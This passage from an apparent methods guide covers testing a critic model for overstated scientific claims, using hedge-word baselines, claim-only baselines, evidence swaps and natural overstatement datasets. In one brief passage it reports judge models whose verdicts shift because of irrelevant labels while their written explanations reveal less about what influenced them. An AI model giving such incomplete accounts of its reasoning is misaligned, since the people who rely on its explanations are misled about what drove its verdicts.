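| Weakened claim | Its own | 500 | Half sound, half overstated | Stops the direction of the edit from deciding the label |

The training set has 5,000 examples with edited claims and 5,000 with unedited ones. Half of each group is overstated, so predicting overstatement from whether a claim was edited would be no more accurate than guessing.

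The set would still fail if the critic could detect altered evidence as well as edited claims. An unedited claim is always sound with its own evidence and always overstated with altered evidence. An edited claim is usually overstated with its own evidence and always sound with altered evidence. A critic could therefore label 90% of the set correctly from these edits alone, so every evidence passage should go through the same restatement.

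Teams can make far more examples than they need and then keep the difficult ones. Liu and colleagues kept an added example only if the first reward model's predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. Teams should check the labels before filtering this way, just as they should before keeping only the flaws that a critic misses.

### Splitting the data

All versions of a claim, including its paraphrases and its pairings with altered evidence, should stay on the same side of the train-test split. A random split would put near-copies of many training claims in the test set, and the critic may then reproduce labels it memorised in training.

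All claims from one paper must also be on the same side of the split between training and test data, because several may depend on the same table or description of the methods. James and colleagues split their data by paper and kept all NeurIPS papers out of training, so part of their test covers a conference absent from the training data. When a claim is paired with evidence from another study, both papers must be on the same side.

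At least one type of edit should appear only in the test set. When Joshi and He trained a model on examples edited by inserting words, it scored 79% on new insertions but 55% on edits that changed a negation. A model trained on the same number of ordinary examples scored 69% on the negation edits. An overstatement team could train on edits that change certainty or causality and keep edits that widen the population for testing.

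At least one editing model should also be kept out of training and used only at test time, since each model has habits of wording. Schuster and colleagues tested a classifier trained on PAWS, a dataset whose sentences were made by swapping words and by translating text into another language and back. Its F1 score was 93 on PAWS but 60 at recognising factual changes in real Wikipedia edits, where a simple rule that measured how much of the sentence had changed scored 64.

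The test set can separate the two effects by combining familiar and new edit types with familiar and new editing models. If scores drop only when the editing model is new, the critic has probably learned the familiar model's style. If they drop only when the edit type is new, it has learned particular kinds of overstatement.

People should make the final check of the test labels. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) compares language models with human judges on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It warns that if the model checking the pairs and the model being tested score the same sentences higher, the check favours pairs the tested model will get right. A language model could distort an overstatement test in the same way if it removed every edit whose label did not match its own output.

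## Checking the critic against a hedge-word baseline

A trained critic should first beat the hedge-word baseline, a simple classifier whose only inputs are the number of hedges and the number of boosters in a claim. The baseline doesn't receive the evidence, so if it scores as well as the critic on a test set, the critic's score doesn't show that the critic compares claims with evidence.

### Where the word lists come from

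In 2005, Hyland, the linguist whose account of hedges and boosters Thelwall uses, published a taxonomy of the words writers use to guide readers and show commitment. Researchers still derive dictionaries from it. *Style over Substance?* (2026) used such dictionaries to add hedges to confident rewrites of 504 papers, and three language models acting as peer reviewers then gave the papers lower scores. Hedges alone can therefore change a model's scores, so a critic built on such a model may react to them even before training.

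Biomedical text processing produced the first large test sets. In the BioScope corpus (2008), Veronika Vincze and colleagues marked the words that express speculation or negation in biomedical texts, along with the text each word affects. In the CoNLL-2010 shared task, a competition at a language-processing conference, teams then built systems to detect hedges and their scope. Later work extended the annotation to encyclopedia articles and news. Because these corpora mark which words express doubt but not whether the doubt fits any evidence, they can test a word list but can't supply labels for a critic.

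Recent word lists vary greatly in size. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses only 12 hedges, such as "might" and "perhaps", and seven boosters, such as "clearly". *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) merges two earlier sources into a list of 536 terms. Three reviewers judged that 386 of these make a sentence less certain, 46 make it more certain, and 104, including "conclusion", do neither. A long list can therefore contain few boosters, which matter here because adding them is a standard way to strengthen a claim.

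A hedge-word list can also score each term by how much confidence it expresses. For *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), a language model wrote 20 sentences around each expression, and evaluators gave up to 180 confidence scores per expression. A baseline with such scores could treat "probably" and "my random guess is" differently, whereas a plain count gives one point to each.

### Counting words and fitting the classifier

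The counting rules in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* are a good starting point for the baseline. They match whole words, so "may" is not found inside "maybe", and they use wildcards, so "seem" also covers "seems" and "seemed". They also skip a match if a word such as "not" or "never" appears within the three words before it, so "not clearly" doesn't count as a booster.

Ambiguous words need more care. "Likely" is on that list of hedges, but in "nurses who walk are less likely to report poor sleep" it describes frequency rather than doubt. *Hype or not?* (Batalo, Shimomoto and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with promotional adjectives in biomedical grant applications. "Robust" is often empty praise, but a "robust immune response" is an ordinary description, and "first" can be a claim of priority or just part of a phrase like "the first week of treatment".

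A team can drop an ambiguous word from the list or count it only in certain phrases, such as "it is likely that". It should try both on validation data and keep whichever gives the stronger baseline. The team could also use a language model to classify each use of the word, but it should report that as a separate baseline because it is no longer a word count.

The classifier itself is a logistic regression with two inputs, the number of hedges *h* and the number of boosters *b*:

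P(overstated) = σ(β₀ + β₁*h* + β₂*b*)

σ is the same function as in the pairwise loss, and the three weights are fitted to the training data. If those data are strengthened pairs, β₁ will usually be negative and β₂ positive. The table applies invented weights of 1, −2 and 1.5 to claims about the nurses, with the survey as evidence.

| Claim | Hedges | Boosters | Baseline's probability of overstatement | Correct label |
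|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily walking may be associated with fewer reports of poor sleep | 1 | 0 | 27% | Sound |
| Daily walking is associated with fewer reports of poor sleep | 0 | 0 | 73% | Sound |
| Daily walking reduces reports of poor sleep | 0 | 0 | 73% | Overstated |
| Daily walking clearly reduces reports of poor sleep | 0 | 1 | 92% | Overstated |
| Daily walking may cure insomnia in adults | 1 | 0 | 27% | Overstated |

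The baseline can't distinguish "is associated" from "reduces" because neither is on the hedge-word list. It accepts the insomnia claim because the claim contains "may".

The baseline should learn from the same training examples as the critic and appear beside it in the results for every test set. In the 10,000-example set proposed in the previous section, about half of the hedged claims and half of the unhedged ones are overstated, so a logistic regression fitted to that set will learn weights close to zero and do badly on every test set, even one where hedges predict the label well. It is therefore worth fitting a second version on part of each test set and scoring it on the rest, to show how well word counts alone could predict the labels in that set.

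Test labels based on an automatic score for the certainty of the wording would reward the shortcut, as naive labels do. Abu Ahmad and colleagues used such a score as a stand-in for overclaiming because they had no dedicated metric.

### How many hedges a list misses

The most detailed recent test of hedge lists comes from work on AI memory. Many AI systems rewrite conversations into short notes and rely on the notes later. In an example from *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), a user says "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", and the system stores as a dated fact that Alice became an administrator. The note is an overstatement if the conversation is its only evidence. Kwon wrote a program, called a gate, that compares each note with its source and mostly uses word lists to flag lost hedges, attributions and other qualifications.

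Kwon tested the lists with 105,596 sentences that other researchers had annotated, including sentences from BioScope. Half of the documents in the hedge and negation data were available for improving the lists and the other half for testing them. The attribution data came with its own split. *Precision* is the share of flagged sentences that contain the feature, and *recall* is the share of sentences with the feature that the list flags.

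| Feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Conditions ("if") | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Hedges | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Attribution | 0.91 | 0.49 |

Kwon's explanation is that English has only a few explicit ways to say "not" but no fixed set of ways to say "I am not sure" or "someone told me". Searching the development documents for missing terms raised recall for negation from 0.88 to 0.94, after which no other term met the inclusion rule. The same search raised recall for hedges from 0.47 to 0.66 but left many hedges undetected.

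A second experiment shows how badly a list can overfit. Kwon wrote a set of unusual hedges and attributions, then added 40 terms to the lists to catch them. Recall on that set rose from 25% to 92%, but on a set written afterwards it was only 14%. Three more rounds of additions raised it to 29% (four cases out of 14). A hedge-word baseline built from a team's own edits could overfit in the same way, doing very well on new claims from the same editor but failing on anyone else's wording.

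Kwon gave a small language model sentences one at a time and asked whether each contained a hedge and which words expressed it. On 200 test sentences, the model's recall was 0.79, compared with 0.62 for the hedge-word list, and their precision was almost the same. Since the model's input includes no evidence, its answers could replace the hedge-word count to make a stronger baseline that still depends only on wording.

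### When a word list beats a model

Kwon also gave two of Anthropic's models each stored note with its source and asked whether the note would mislead a later reader. Kwon compared their answers with the gate's on notes from actual runs and on cases designed to be hard.

| Test set | Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 real notes, 20 of them misleading | Word-based gate | 0.73 | 0.95 |
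| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 46 constructed cases, 26 of them misleading | Word-based gate | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

On the real notes, the gate caught 19 of the 20 misleading ones and Sonnet caught ten, but the gate also raised about seven false alarms to Sonnet's one. The models often explained that a note preserved the core fact, which was usually true, but the problem was the missing hedge. An overstatement critic could make the same mistake with a plausible claim whose central finding is correct.

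This comparison deserves caution because the test sets are small and Kwon tried only one set of instructions for the models. The real notes probably favoured the gate, since the paper gives the same precision and recall for them (0.73 and 0.95) as for the notes Kwon used to choose one of the gate's thresholds. Kwon wrote the constructed cases to get past a word list, which favoured the model. The ranking therefore seems to depend on how a test set was made, so a critic and its baseline should be compared on more than one.

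The paper's table of claims marks three as retracted. One was that the gate would miss fewer cases if a language model could also flag notes the gate had passed. The combination reached 93% recall on the constructed cases, but on real notes it caught nothing new and lowered precision by seven points.

Kwon's other two retractions concern notes made from business emails. The first withdrew the reading of the gate's precision, about one correct flag in three, as a measure of its quality. Only two of the 29 bad notes in that set had lost a hedge or similar qualification, so the gate had few real cases to find. The other 27 were wrong, invented or inferred. The second withdrew a recall figure that counted invented claims as misses, though the gate was never meant to detect them. A hedge-word baseline can likewise look poor on a test set where few of the faults involve hedges.

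Kwon, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, labelled the email notes alone. When Kwon relabelled 40 of them without seeing the first labels, only 28 matched. The results on how many hedges the lists find are more reliable, because they use other people's annotations and far more sentences.

In one failure in the paper, "Alice can access the test server" became "Alice has server access", which widens the claim's scope. A check for dropped modifiers such as "test" also flagged 86 of 89 notes that were fine, because summaries drop modifiers all the time. A word list helps little with scope, so a critic has the most room to beat the baseline on edits that widen it.

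### How easily a model can learn the shortcut

A model doesn't need much training to distinguish hedged sentences from confident ones. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tests this on sentences that say someone is an administrator, some flatly and some with a hedge such as "probably". Kwon used a small embedding model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then fitted a linear probe, a classifier that uses only a weighted sum of these numbers. The probe separated the hedged sentences from the confident ones perfectly, even for people whose names it had not seen. The embedding model is a general-purpose one for text search, so it captured the difference without any training on overstatement.

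Perfect scores from probes can be misleading. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) attributes a probe's 100% accuracy in identifying three types of reasoning entirely to differences in task format. Kwon's sentences follow templates, so the probe trained on them may have learned a few phrases and nothing general about doubt. But a few phrases are enough to give a critic a shortcut, and strengthened pairs made by rule are as repetitive as Kwon's sentences.

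A related result suggests that a model can represent confidence separately from correctness. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted one probe to the confidence a Qwen model stated in its own answers and another to its accuracy. The two probes used almost perpendicular directions in the model's activations (cosine below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction). The experiment studied a model's own answers, not claims in papers, but it makes it more plausible that a critic could learn how confident a claim sounds without learning whether the confidence is justified.

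### A balanced test of wording

The most direct way to expose a critic that counts hedges is to test it on claims where hedging doesn't predict the label. A balanced test set has equal numbers of hedged sound claims, hedged overstated claims, unhedged sound claims, and unhedged overstated claims.

| | Sound | Overstated |
|---|---|---|
| **Hedged** | "Daily walking may be associated with fewer reports of poor sleep", with the survey | "Daily walking may cure insomnia in adults", with the survey |
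| **Unhedged** | "Daily walking reduces reports of poor sleep", with the randomised trial | "Daily walking reduces reports of poor sleep", with the survey |

In the top-left and bottom-right groups, the wording and the correct label agree, because the hedged claim is sound and the unhedged one is overstated. In the other two groups they conflict. If *s* is the share of agreeing cases in a test set, a critic's accuracy is

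accuracy = *s* × (accuracy where they agree) + (1 − *s*) × (accuracy where they conflict).

Suppose a critic is right 90% of the time when wording and label agree and 40% of the time when they conflict. It scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85% on a set where they agree in 90% of cases, but 65% on a set where they agree in half.

| | Accuracy, agreeing cases | Accuracy, conflicting cases | Score with 90% agreeing | Score on a balanced set |
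|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critic | 90% | 40% | 85% | 65% |
| Hedge count with a complete list | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Perfect reader of the evidence | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The hedge-word count is more accurate than the critic on the first set and less accurate on the balanced one. The critic must be using something besides hedges, since a pure hedge count would get every conflicting case wrong. But the critic's 40% accuracy on those cases is worse than guessing, so in most of them it gives the same answer as the hedge count. The results should therefore include accuracy for each of the four groups as well as the average.

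A balanced set also measures the conflicting cases more precisely. If 90% of 1,000 test claims agree, only 100 conflict, and the 40% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. With 500 conflicting cases, the margin is about 4 points.

Naive strengthening produces almost no conflicting cases, but a team can make them with the same control edits and altered evidence as in the training set.

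Each group should also draw on the same mix of fields. In Thelwall's data, hedges are almost universal in most journals but less common in one on fractals and one on electronics, perhaps because formal mathematics needs fewer, and boosters are more common where hedges are rarer. If most of the unhedged sound claims came from mathematics and most of the unhedged overstatements from medicine, a critic could tell them apart by topic.

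### Reading the results

If the critic and the baseline tie on an unbalanced set, the test is too easy to show what the critic has learned. They may still make different mistakes, so it helps to compare their answers claim by claim. If they agree on nearly every claim, the critic is probably relying on the same hedge words. A tie on a balanced set is worse, because the baseline scores only about 50% there, which is no better than guessing.

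The critic can beat the baseline for several reasons, including a poor word list. Suppose a test set has 500 hedged and 500 unhedged claims, and the presence or absence of a hedge word gives the correct label for 90% of each. A critic that detects every hedge word and uses nothing else scores 90%. The table shows the baseline's score when its list misses some hedge words but produces no false alarms.

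| Share of hedged claims the list detects | Baseline's accuracy | Critic's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0 points |
| 79% | 82% | 8 points |
| 66% | 76% | 14 points |
| 14% | 56% | 34 points |

Kwon measured the lower three recall figures, which are for the small model, the improved list and the list's first test on unfamiliar phrases. The critic is the same in every row and never uses the evidence, so its whole lead comes from gaps in the list. A team can check for this by measuring its list's recall on a few hundred hand-marked test claims.

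A word list's errors may also be systematic. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) studied the public statements of financial and political commentators. Keyword scoring suggested that they spoke more emphatically when they were more pessimistic, with a correlation of 0.85 for the investor Ray Dalio. When a language model classified the same kind of material sentence by sentence, Dalio's correlation fell to 0.21, which was not statistically significant, and the investor Cathie Wood's was negative. The model could also have made errors, but the gap shows that the choice of measure can create or remove a pattern.

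Even with a good list, a critic can beat the baseline by relying on words outside it, such as "reduces". Batalo and colleagues give a useful example, because their task was to decide from a single sentence, without evidence, whether an adjective was promotional.

| Method | Accuracy | Average F1 over both labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "hype" | 72% | 0.42 |
| Classifier using the words in the sentence, without their order | 78% | 0.67 |
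| Two experienced researchers without the annotation guidelines | 77% | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, a small language model | 86% | 0.81 |

BERT beat the word-based classifier by about 9 points, and it must have done so by making better use of the sentence itself. An overstatement critic could also beat a hedge count by making better use of the claim alone, so a win over this baseline shows only that the critic does more than count the listed words. To find out whether the critic's advantage comes from the evidence, a team has to compare it with a claim-only baseline, a trained model that reads the full claim without its evidence.

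The first row of the table shows why every report should also include a classifier that always gives the most common answer. On the hype sentences alone, this classifier had an F1 score of 0.84, slightly above the researchers' 0.82, although it never identified an ordinary use of an adjective. A hedge-word baseline can also give nearly the same answer every time on machine-learning abstracts, because most claims there contain no hedges and the count is nearly always zero.

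## Testing whether the critic reads the evidence or recognises the edit

A word list misses several kinds of edit artifact. A language model that rewrites a claim may also smooth its grammar, so the edited claims may read better than the originals. Editing models also tend to reuse certain words and sentence patterns. Length can reveal the label, because deleting a hedge shortens the claim. An edited claim may also no longer fit the text around it. If the abstract of the nurses' study says that walking "reduces" poor sleep and the next sentence begins "This association", a critic could detect the edit from this mismatch without reading the survey.

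A model trained on inserted errors can depend heavily on such a cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tests judges, language models that read the log of an AI agent's run and identify the step that caused it to fail. In one benchmark, an extra instruction made an agent in a text game go wrong at a single step, and the steps after it contained no written reasoning. Two Qwen models fine-tuned on these logs found the faulty step at least 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1, without such training, found it 58.8% of the time. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error unchanged. The smaller Qwen model's accuracy fell by 98 or 99 percentage points, depending on the training run, and the larger one's fell by 31 or 36. Before fine-tuning, the same added text had reduced the larger model's accuracy by only 4.5 points.

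### How the problem came to light

Researchers found the same weakness in datasets for natural language inference. For one of them, SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave a simple classifier only the new sentence. It chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. The workers had fallen into habits, such as using "nobody" in false sentences and adding a purpose to ones that might be true. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested ten datasets and found that on six of them, a model shown only one sentence of each pair clearly did better than always guessing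 the most common label.

Fact-checking data had the same problem. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) reported in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* that BERT could label 61.7% of FEVER's claims correctly without any evidence, when guessing would get a third right. Phrases such as "did not" and "failed to" predicted that a claim was false, because annotators had often written false claims by negating true ones.

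In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise texts just enough to change the correct label, and used the results for both training and testing. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that the experts who build a dataset should make small changes to its test examples, usually ones that change the right answer. A *contrast set* is a group of these near-identical examples. Across ten datasets, models scored up to 25% lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests.

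Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't remove the artifacts. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. Classifiers given only the new sentence reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the models' data, compared with 72% on the human data. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its false sentences.

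### Four tests

| Test | Procedure | Result if the critic reads the evidence | Result if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-only baseline | Train a second model on the same claims without their evidence | The critic scores well above the baseline | The two score about the same |
| Edited-or-not classifier | Reword claims without changing their strength, and train a classifier to spot the reworded ones | The critic's scores stay the same after rewording | Its scores rise after rewording |
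| Evidence swap | Keep the claim and make its evidence stronger or weaker | The score falls with stronger evidence and rises with weaker evidence | The score barely moves |
| Held-out editor | Test on edits by a person or model whose edits were absent from training | Accuracy stays about the same | Accuracy falls |

### The claim-only baseline

The baseline should be the same kind of model as the critic, trained on the same examples and labels. Otherwise the critic may score higher just because it is a better model.

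The baseline's maximum score also depends on the test set. If the test set has the same composition as the 10,000-example training set proposed earlier, no claim-only model can get more than 60% right, because most of the claims appear once with each label. On ordinary strengthened pairs, the baseline could come close to 100%, so the critic could score little higher even if it used the evidence.

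Looking separately at the claims that the baseline gets wrong helps show whether the critic reads the evidence. When Gururangan and colleagues did this, the accuracy of the best of three inference models fell from 86.5% on all SNLI test pairs to 72.7% on the pairs that their one-sentence classifier had missed. Most of the model's correct answers were on pairs that the classifier also got right, but it must have used the caption for many of the others.

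Two models can differ in this way even when their overall accuracy is the same. On another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, GPT-4.1 and a simple classifier that was given one step at a time each located 82 of 163 errors, but only 36 were the same. GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 81 errors that the classifier missed.

A critic can also lose to the baseline because its evidence is poor. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested systems on ClimateCheck, which pairs social-media claims about climate with scientific abstracts. A model that saw only the claims was right 61.8% of the time and beat every system that searched for evidence. Across the datasets they studied, replacing the search results with passages chosen by annotators raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. A team should therefore test the critic on hand-picked evidence before concluding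 that it ignores evidence.

### The edited-or-not classifier

An editor rewords a sample of sound and overstated claims without making them stronger or weaker. A classifier learns to tell the reworded claims from untouched ones and is then tested on new papers. The editor keeps the strength constant because a classifier trained on strengthened claims could succeed by detecting bold wording, just as OpenAI's discriminators could succeed by finding the bug.

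The traces an edit leaves may depend on the kind of text. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell revised movie reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On the short sentences of SNLI, it did about as well as always answering "revised", which was right 66.7% of the time. Reviews are much longer, so editors have more room to leave traces. If the critic reads a claim inside its abstract, the classifier should read the whole abstract too.

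A successful classifier shows that the editor leaves traces, but the critic may not use them. The second half of the test checks whether it does by comparing the critic's scores for each claim before and after rewording, with the evidence unchanged. Xu and Gao ran a version of this check on the text-game logs. After another model had reworded the faulty steps, a classifier that read each step alone still found 273 of 285. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 found about as many faulty steps as before the rewording, so they did not seem to depend on the exact phrasing.

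### The evidence swap

The evidence swap tests the critic most directly, because the claim's wording stays the same while the correct label changes. The table gives invented scores from two critics, from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). The claims are about nurses at one hospital. In the "weaker survey", the researcher tested 20 habits and only walking gave a result.

| Claim | Evidence | Correct label | Critic A | Critic B |
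|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily walking reduces reports of poor sleep | Survey | Overstated | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| The same claim | Survey, reworded with the same facts | Overstated | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| The same claim | Randomised trial | Sound | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Daily walking is associated with fewer reports of poor sleep | Survey | Sound | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| The same claim | Weaker survey | Overstated | 0.62 | 0.20 |

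With the original survey, both critics label the two claims correctly and are almost indistinguishable. Critic A passes the swap because its score for "reduces" falls by 0.70 when a trial replaces the survey, and its score for "is associated" rises by 0.50 when the survey gets weaker. Critic B fails because its scores move by only 0.04 and 0.02, about as much as when the survey is reworded.

If every evidence swap reverses the correct label, a critic that ignores the evidence gets the swapped version right exactly when it gets the original wrong, so one that scores 85% with the original evidence scores 15% after the swap. Such a critic also scores zero on Gardner and colleagues' *contrast consistency*, the share of sets in which a model gets every version right. Random guessing on pairs would score 25%.

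We can use Kaushik and colleagues' data to interpret results between these extremes. They compared models trained on all of SNLI before and after workers revised the captions to change the label.

| Model | Original captions | Revised captions |
|---|---|---|
| Small network that sees only the second sentence | 69% | 15% |
| BERT, which sees both sentences | 90% | 54% |

BERT lost a lot of accuracy but still far outperformed the network that couldn't see the captions, so it had learned to use them to some extent. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They took examples that a one-sentence model labels correctly and edited the other sentence to change the label. Models trained on both sentences could still use the edited sentence, despite strong cues in the unchanged one. A high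 claim-only baseline is therefore a reason to run the evidence swap, but it doesn't prove that the critic ignores evidence.

A critic could pass a simple swap by reading only the evidence, for example by raising its score whenever the evidence contains the word "questionnaire". Schuster and colleagues avoided this by adding an opposing claim and opposing evidence to pairs from FEVER. Three models that had scored 81% to 86% on ordinary FEVER claims scored below 60% on the resulting data, where guessing gives 50%. VitaminC later used the same design with Wikipedia edits, and the pair of studies on walking and coffee described earlier applies it to overstatement.

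The swap is needed even when the critic explains its verdict in writing. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added labels to answers without changing the answers. Every tested model's verdicts shifted to some extent, most strongly with labels about time and education. The closed models, including Claude and GPT-4o, were no less biased than the open ones but revealed less about what had influenced them. A critic could likewise quote the methods section after reacting mainly to the verb.

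### The held-out editor

The critic's accuracy may fall with a new editor simply because that editor makes subtler changes. It is best to have the familiar and new editors apply the same types of edit to the same unseen claims.

A critic that ignores the evidence may still keep some of its accuracy, because editors share habits that it can recognise. The table gives the accuracy of Proebsting and Poliak's classifiers, which saw only one sentence of each pair. Guessing would be right about a third of the time.

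| Source of training sentences | Tested on people's sentences | Tested on Llama 2's | Tested on Mistral's | Tested on GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

The classifier trained on Llama's sentences fell by only ten points on GPT-4's, although it never saw a caption, so a critic that loses ten points with a new editor could still be relying on artifacts. The team should run the claim-only baseline on the same test to see how well the editors' shared habits alone predict the label. In these data, classifiers trained on a model's sentences did worst on people's sentences, which suggests that a team using models to edit its training claims should hold out a human editor as well as another model.

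The held-out editor should also have different instructions. Proebsting and Poliak found that many of the most revealing words appeared in the models' prompt. Gururangan and colleagues had noticed something similar among the crowd workers, whose guidelines used the example "There are animals outdoors". If an editing prompt's only example changes "may be associated with" to "reduces", any model given that prompt would probably produce many claims with "reduces".

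### What a critic that passes may still get wrong

An artifact can lie in the combination of claim and evidence, where a claim-only baseline can't detect it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by putting a code word in each sentence of a pair. The two words together predicted the label, though neither did alone. They found a milder case in the real SNLI data, where giving a one-sentence classifier just the last noun of the caption as well raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%. Given the word "camera", for instance, it correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" as false, apparently because people in the training captions smile at cameras.

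An overstatement critic could learn to call a causal verb too strong whenever "questionnaire" appears near the name of the habit. This rule would give the right answer in many evidence swaps, including the one with the nurses' survey and trial. It would fail on a sound trial that assigned nurses to walk and then measured their sleep with a questionnaire.

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets can reveal a model's faults but cannot confirm that it is right, because nobody can write every relevant variation. Joshi and He's point that training edits may change too few features also applies to test edits. If every swap turns a survey into a trial, the critic may pass without learning that a very small sample or an unsuitable measure of sleep also limits a claim.

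The critic can also use the evidence correctly but still flag a sound claim because its cut-off is wrong. If "reduces" scores 0.90 with the survey and 0.60 with the trial, the critic has responded to the evidence, but a cut-off of 0.5 still flags the claim when the trial supports it.

All four tests use edited claims or evidence, and natural faults can leave different clues. Xu and Gao compared two classifiers on 468 failed runs by AI agents. One used the text of each step, and the other used only features such as the step's position and length. On inserted errors, the text classifier was right 64% of the time and the other 45%. The text gave no advantage on errors the agents made themselves, where the text classifier was right 58% of the time and the other 63%.

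## Measuring performance on natural overstatement

No published study appears to have trained a critic on strengthened claims and then tested it on natural overstatement. But researchers have judged many examples of natural overstatement for other purposes, and a team could use those examples as a test.

Wright and Augenstein's pairs of press releases and abstracts are one such set. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used abstracts that presented disappointing cancer trial results favourably. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared thousands of language model summaries with the original texts. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) examined the accounts of earlier work that language models give researchers.

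| Material | Size | Who judged it | Agreement | Kinds of overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press releases and abstracts, Wright and Augenstein | 663 pairs, 144 of them exaggerated | Researchers in two earlier studies | Kappa 0.88 in the first study; the second coded everything twice and settled differences by discussion | Causality |
| Cancer abstracts, Yun and colleagues | 30 overstated abstracts and 30 neutral rewrites | Two trained evaluators | Discussed until they agreed | Benefit claimed from a non-significant result |
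| Summaries by ten models, Peters and Chin-Yee | 4,900 summaries of 300 texts | Two experts, and a third who coded 100 texts | Kappa 0.79 to 0.95 | Scope, tense and advice |
| Answers about earlier research, Zyskind | 40 questions put to six systems | Language models | Kappa 0.80 for whole answers, 0.54 to 0.81 for claims about single papers | How much a cited paper has already done |

Smaller or noisier natural sources include the published claims that James and colleagues scored, the author revisions in Tan and Lee's corpus, and Kwon's notes from real AI memory systems.

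### Press releases

Wright and Augenstein took their labels from two British studies. The first, *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014), covered the 462 health-related press releases about published studies that 20 leading universities issued in 2011. Coding one release with its paper and news stories took three to four hours. The second, *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019), repeated the work on 348 releases from 2014 and 2015.

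Both teams looked for three faults, and counted one when a press release went beyond its journal article. The table gives the share of relevant press releases with each fault.

| Fault | 2011 | 2014 and 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that is absent from the paper or more direct than the paper's | 40% | 51% |
| A stronger causal claim than the paper makes from correlational data | 33% | 27% |
| A finding in animals or cells presented as one about humans | 36% | 21% |

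The last two faults resemble edits that a training set would include, since going from mice to people widens the population. But none of the edits described earlier turns a finding into advice, so training data built from them would contain no examples like "nurses should walk every day".

Advice is also the hardest of the three to label. In an example from Bratton and colleagues, a press officer reports a link between chocolate and lower disease risk and adds a warning not to eat too much chocolate. Their rules count the warning as exaggerated advice if the paper doesn't contain it, even though it makes the story more cautious.

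Wright and Augenstein kept only the causal labels. They trained on 100 pairs and tested on the rest, which should be 563, though their paper also gives 553. They scored models by the average F1 over three labels (downplays, same, exaggerates). Always answering "same" would score about 25 out of 100. A model trained directly on the 100 pairs scored 29, and their best method scored 61. That method had an advantage because it graded the strength of each sentence separately and compared the grades, which is also how the experts' labels were derived.

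The models had the most trouble when one text said that something may be a cause and the other said that it is. This would be the easiest edit to spot in a minimal pair, but press officers usually rewrite the whole sentence, so a model can't detect it by looking for a missing "may".

According to Bratton and colleagues, later research found that readers don't consistently distinguish "might increase" from "is linked to" or "is associated with", even though the scale does. A team could therefore score its critic on this set both with all the labels and without the pairs that differ only in this way.

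### Spin in medical abstracts

Medical researchers divide spin into three groups, and *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) gives examples of each. Misleading reporting includes leaving out a planned outcome that showed no effect. Inappropriate interpretation includes causal language that the data don't justify. Inappropriate extrapolation includes applying a result to patients the trial didn't study.

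A critic trained on strengthened claims should detect some of the misleading interpretation and extrapolation, but nothing in its training teaches it to detect omissions. Omissions and other reporting faults are a large part of spin. *Spin and Methodological Quality of Systematic Reviews and Meta‐Analyses* uses a 21-item checklist for abstracts, and eight of the items concern reporting.

One way to find a missing outcome is to compare the outcomes a trial planned with those it reported. Ajdovec and colleagues tested small prompted models on one step of this, deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same outcome. The best combination had an F1 score of 0.78 on 2,496 pairs that one annotator had labelled. Earlier BERT models trained on this kind of data scored 0.87 to 0.90. Their test set still contained duplicates, which may have made it easier, so the comparison only suggests that training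 helps.

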